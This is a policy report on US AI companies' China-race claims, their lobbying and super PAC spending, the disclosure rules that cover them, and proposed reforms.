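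The American military has used AI in war on a scale that China's has not. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a paper for an Austrian institute and the country's defence ministry, reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, running on Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. China's armed forces are adopting AI too, but public evidence doesn't show them ahead of America's.

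It is also unclear whether a few months' lead in models matters much on the battlefield. Graylin cites reports that the Pentagon planned those strikes with a version of Claude that was 20 months old, because approving a model for classified work can take more than a year. If so, approval delays left the Pentagon's models further behind the frontier than the best Chinese models are. A company that warns of Chinese military AI would then have a better argument for faster approval than for more spending on the latest models.

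### Whether a lead would last

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains why some people expect the leader in AI to dominate. They think AI will become able to do most AI research, which will speed up the leader's progress and widen its lead until nobody can catch up. The leader would use that lead to invent weapons that could cheaply disarm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons, and could then stop everyone else's AI programmes.

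A short lead could matter more if automated research speeds up AI progress. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind the American leader, and the capability of AI systems, however we measure it, doubles every six months. The leader's systems are then twice as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag makes them 64 times as capable.

The figures are invented, but the reasoning explains why some people who know that Chinese models are only months behind still think the lead is important. AI already speeds up AI research, as Amodei argued in September. Nobody knows how far this speedup will go or whether chips and electricity will limit it.

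Graylin thinks the advantage would soon disappear. He points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that software is harder to guard than fissile material. He also says that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. But in these examples, rivals caught up while humans still did most of the research, so they are weaker evidence about a period in which the leader's AI does it.

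There are also reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring military dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The paper's own main objection to the dominance argument is that the leader might lose control of its AI, in which case no country would win.

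Both sides make concessions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Späth calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", but observes that open models keep closing the gap within months. He thinks the outcome depends partly on whether the leading companies can stop others from copying their work.

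Kahl expects a less decisive outcome, in which American companies might keep the lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. Chinese models already made up 41 per cent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its spring 2026 report, more than the American share, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

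No evidence available today can settle whether winning the AI race would bring lasting dominance. A company can reasonably call that outcome a risk, but it has no basis for presenting it as certain.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the American race narrative could push China into racing. It compares the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain overstated foreign threats. It argues that a race would be dangerous because each side would have less time for safety research, would share less of it, and might consider attacking before the other gained a decisive advantage.

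Talk alone could have this effect only if Chinese leaders heard it, concluded that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage and decided that staying out of the race was too dangerous. This is the spiral model applied to speeches. It is plausible, and Chinese officials certainly hear the talk.

Chinese leaders have so far responded in public mostly by presenting China as the cooperative side. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's own plan for governing AI with a call for "global solidarity", as quoted in The Wire China. Graylin writes that neither plan mentions the other country, but the American plan does, objecting to political censorship in Chinese models and to Chinese companies' influence on technical standards.

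The Chinese government responded more sharply to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

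On 18 September Global Times followed with a long article that repeated the American critics' charge of regulatory capture. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, added that the essay could help Anthropic present slower growth as responsible leadership. The article contrasted this with China's open models.

These statements show that Beijing wants people to think the United States hoards AI while China shares it. They don't show what Chinese leaders privately believe about AGI or Amodei. None of the statements announced that China must now race, but a government that had secretly decided to race might say the same things.

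Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gave a more useful explanation of why chip controls make cooperation on safety difficult. She told reporters that each country wants to make sure the other can't control a technology it depends on.

Chips provide the best evidence that China has changed its behaviour. Graylin says American controls clearly accelerated the development of Chinese alternatives, although these remain one or two generations behind. But China was responding to the controls, and it had wanted its own chip industry since well before 2022. AI developers' speeches can have contributed only to the extent that they helped bring about or tighten the controls.

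Chinese AI releases can also strengthen the American case for racing. After Moonshot released K3, Fortune suggested that the model might lead Washington to loosen its rules for American companies or encourage those who want to cripple China's AI industry. K3 could have this effect even if Moonshot built it only to win customers.

It is too early to say whether talk of an AI race is causing one. A Chinese state programme to build AGI would be strong evidence if its internal papers cited American claims as the reason for it, but no such programme is publicly known.

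## What today's disclosure rules show about AI developers' race claims

Researchers can download and test a Chinese model, but they depend mostly on legally required disclosures to learn what an American company hoped to gain by warning about it. Anthropic's *2028* essay is a good test of the disclosure rules because it combined a warning about China with specific requests and came out on 14 May 2026, in the middle of a lobbying quarter.

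### One warning in the lobbying records

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven lobbyists and the government bodies they lobbied: both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The company spent $1.97 million that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

In the report, Anthropic listed the subjects of two of the three requests in *2028*, export controls and distillation, along with the numbers of related bills such as the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The essay's third request, for government help in selling American AI abroad, does not appear by name.

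The word "China" does not appear either. The form requires a company to list the bills it lobbied on, but not to say whether it supported them, what its lobbyists argued or what evidence they gave. A reader therefore can't tell whether the lobbyists described the Chinese threat more alarmingly in private than Anthropic did in its essay.

The spending figure is also hard to interpret because the report gives a single total for everything. The longest list in the report has 25 entries, including health care and children's safety online. Spending on export controls could have been 5 per cent of the total, about $100,000, or 80 per cent, about $1.6 million.

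Anthropic's list of lobbyists leaves out the people who make the company's case in public. The law generally counts employees as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying. Dario Amodei can therefore discuss China with a senator without appearing in the report. Tarun Chhabra is not on the list either, and his 2025 Senate testimony would not have counted as a lobbying contact.

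Anthropic's report is fairly detailed for the industry. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives a total of $890,000 and lists four lobbyists, but describes their subjects only in broad terms such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright". It contains no bill numbers, although the law requires them where practicable. The report would look much the same whether the lobbyists discussed general policy or only China.

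### What the other records add

A search of federal contracts would find nothing about *2028*, which asked for rules rather than purchases. Even when a company sells something, a contract database doesn't show what persuaded the buyer.

Published consultation responses, such as OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, are much more useful because they contain both the warning and the request. But companies write them knowing that the public will read them, and outsiders can't compare them with what the same companies say in meetings.

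Election filings show who gave money to a political committee and which candidates it supported or opposed, but not the wording of its advertisements.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reports | Total spending, subjects, some bills, lobbyists and the bodies they contacted | The company's position, arguments and evidence, and its advertising to the public |
| Contract databases | Buyer, ceiling and money committed | The reasons for buying, and many prototype agreements |
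| Consultation responses | The claim about China and the ask | Private meetings |
| Election filings | Donors to political committees, candidates and the first company paid | Donors to many nonprofits, and the text of advertisements |

### How much the developers spend on lobbying

The Next Web gives these totals for federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
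| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

Anthropic reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, so its spending rose by about 25% in the second. By the end of June it had spent more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

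Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any big technology company in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter.

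That implies about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The watchdog seems to have added amounts reported by outside lobbying firms. This may count some money twice, because a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays those firms. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

None of these sums measures how much anyone spent talking about China. For *Generative Influence* (2026), Public Citizen searched the reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers" and found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. Nobody can search for race arguments in the same way, because the reports do not contain them.

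### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Much larger sums go into elections. Super PACs, political committees that must name their donors, can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest one in AI is Leading the Future, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025. Transformer reported that it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

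Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political money, identifies the network's main backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife. One affiliate, Think Big, works on Democratic races, and another, American Mission, works on Republican ones.

Leading the Future raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of about $75 million. But Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. The other $65 million could be pledges, donations received after March, or money that went directly to affiliates. One affiliate, a nonprofit called Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

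Money also moves between the committees. According to Citation Needed, American Mission raised $250,000 but spent $16.3 million, while a newer affiliate, Building the Future, raised nothing and spent $2.5 million. Most of the money presumably came from Leading the Future, so readers can still trace it to named donors with some effort.

The spending is harder to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stricter election rules, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about Think Big and American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Campaigns commonly pay consultants who then hire subcontractors,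 so the dispute is partly about whether these corporations did any real work.

Later in the campaign, Sledge analysed the networks' spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). By then the payments through new Delaware corporations had passed $30 million, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The same analysis found that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, an unsuccessful candidate for Congress who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. That is almost seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

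In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to the nonprofit in the Public First network, which favours more regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, their leaders and investors. That total includes money from Anthropic, so it does not measure spending on a single policy, let alone on a single message about China.

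AI super PAC spending did not reliably win elections. Most of the Republicans these groups supported in November lost, as did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Politicians might still avoid AI regulation for fear that the super PACs would oppose them as they opposed Bores, but disclosure filings would not show that influence.

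Federal law prohibits government contractors from giving to federal candidates, parties or super PACs, but their executives can give their own money. Brockman's donations therefore don't show that OpenAI decided to make them, although he would profit if they helped the company.

### Meta's committees and the American Edge Project

Meta's role is easier to establish. It started two super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in other states. *The New York Times* reported that the company had set aside $65 million for them in 2026, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Both work on state elections, where disclosure rules vary by state.

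Meta also funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, puts Meta's contribution at more than $85 million and describes advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China surge ahead.

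This is some of the best evidence that a frontier developer has paid for race claims aimed at the public. Meta had a clear incentive, since it would have to comply with the state laws the group opposed. But the available figures don't show how much of Meta's money went to the China advertisements, or whether its executives believed them. Viewers who saw only the group's name also wouldn't know that Meta was paying.

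### Who paid the influencers

Build American AI was behind the 2026 campaign that paid influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. *WIRED* first reported the story. According to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relays that reporting, the campaign encouraged influencers to say that China's progress endangered American jobs, private data and national security.

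Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at the group's launch that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. The group mainly wanted to replace state AI laws with federal rules, and it could use fear of China to argue for this preemption.

The videos can be traced to Build American AI, but not to its donors, whom it has not disclosed. The group belongs to the Leading the Future network, whose main donors are public. Brockman or Andreessen Horowitz may have paid for the videos, but so may someone else. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did. William Shearer's employers in 1927 also went undisclosed until he sued them.

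Groups that warn about the dangers of AI also pay online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. With results like these, both sides will probably keep paying, and a rule that covered only industry groups would miss payments by groups like ControlAI.

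### Which of the older rules apply

Frontier developers do not have to register as arms makers just for building powerful models, because general-purpose models are not on the State Department's munitions list. A developer that adapted a model specially for a weapon would probably have to register. Even then, the public might not find out. The 1935 law required the names of registered companies to be published, but the State Department does not routinely publish them today.

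The Commerce Department controls exports of most civilian technology. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's two models applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Stratfor's *U.S.: Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that these temporary limits were a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). If Commerce begins to license models, the public will still learn little from individual applications because they are generally confidential.

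The duty to report fees and political contributions on arms sales covers weapons and services that need a State Department licence, so selling a foreign ministry an ordinary chatbot subscription would not trigger it. But the ban on bribing foreign officials applies to AI developers whatever they sell.

The Byrd Amendment refers to contracts, grants, loans and cooperative agreements, and it isn't clear that it reaches the Pentagon's "other transaction agreements".

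### Officials with ties to AI companies

Lobbying reports can show which lobbyists used to work for the government. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter shows that one of its lobbyists was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another worked at the Defense Department and then for a member of Congress until January 2026. The next quarter's report doesn't list these past jobs, because companies generally have to give this information only when they first list a lobbyist.

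OpenAI's report for late 2025 has the same gap. According to Legis1, OpenAI's lobbyists include a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham.

Former officials may never represent a company on a specific contract or case that they handled in government, and many senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old department. An official who played a major part in awarding a contract worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from that contractor for a year. These rules mostly cover particular contracts, cases and offices, and they did not stop Chhabra from asking the Senate for more of the chip controls he had worked on in the White House.

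People who move from a company into government usually have to avoid specific matters involving their former employer for a year. Officials also may not take part in particular decisions that would affect their own investments, unless they get a waiver. A waiver makes the conflict public but lets the official keep working on the subject. David Sacks received waivers for cryptocurrency and AI while he was the White House's adviser on both.

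Some of the closest ties are past advisory roles and political donations rather than current jobs or investments. Transformer reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has been an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, and that the investor Peter Thiel gave $15 million to support J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman personally. These gifts are publicly known, but that doesn't show whether they changed anyone's opinion of China.

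### The European and British registers

Unlike the American system, the European Union's Transparency Register treats communication campaigns and commissioned research as lobbying if they aim to influence EU policy, so an organisation running advertisements like the American Edge Project's in Brussels would be expected to register. Companies list the laws they are trying to influence, and commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. But companies report their annual spending only as a range, which is less precise than American quarterly totals, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register.

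Britain's lobbying register reveals much less. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients, and they do not have to report their fees or the subjects they discussed. OpenAI's own employees could lobby a minister without registering. Ministers do publish lists of their meetings, usually with a few words about the purpose.

### Whether better rules are possible

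One possible remedy is to require companies to state the policy they want alongside any threat they describe. A developer seeking a ban on Chinese models, for example, might have to write: "Chinese models endanger American data. We want Congress to ban them. We sell competing models." This would add little to *2028*, where Anthropic set out its requests openly, but it would help with private meetings and groups that hide their sponsors.

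A law that required such a statement on every article or speech would raise First Amendment free-speech problems. Officials would have to decide which remarks about China counted as threat claims, and they could use that power against critics. Adding two lines to the existing lobbying report would be safer, one for the company's position on each bill and one for its main arguments. Every lobbyist would have to complete them whatever the subject, so nobody would need to judge the content. In 1954 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may require paid lobbyists to disclose who is paying them. Requiring companies to summarise their arguments goes further, and they would probably challenge it. They could also comply by writing summaries too bland to be informative.

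Independent threat assessments would check whether developers' race claims are accurate, which disclosure rules do not do. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could regularly publish an estimate of how far China lags in AI, using the same tests each time. Intelligence agencies could estimate China's computing power and what Beijing wants from AI.

Government assessors have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and during the missile gap debate the Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. A public assessment should therefore include dissenting estimates and come partly from people outside the agencies that would gain power or money if the public were alarmed. Secrecy is a harder problem. Eisenhower could not correct Symington's claims about Soviet missiles without revealing the U-2 flights. Agencies could publish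 their conclusions and degree of confidence while showing the sources only to congressional committees, but the public would have to trust both the agencies and the committees.

The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules for tracing election money, stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require overturning the legal framework that followed the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Requiring political advertisements to name their large donors is a more modest change, and it would have helped most in the case of Build American AI.

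Donors can have good reasons for wanting privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members faced violence. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. A disclosure rule would be easier to defend if it covered only large gifts and paid advertising on legislation, and exempted ordinary members. Paid influencers could state in the video who had hired them, though viewers would learn little from the sponsor's name if its donors remained secret.

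Congress could start by asking think tank experts who testify at its hearings to disclose large gifts to their organizations from companies with a stake in the subject. The House already asks outside witnesses to disclose relevant federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments. An expert from a think tank funded by Nvidia or Anthropic could still testify about chip controls, but members would know about the funding before the testimony.
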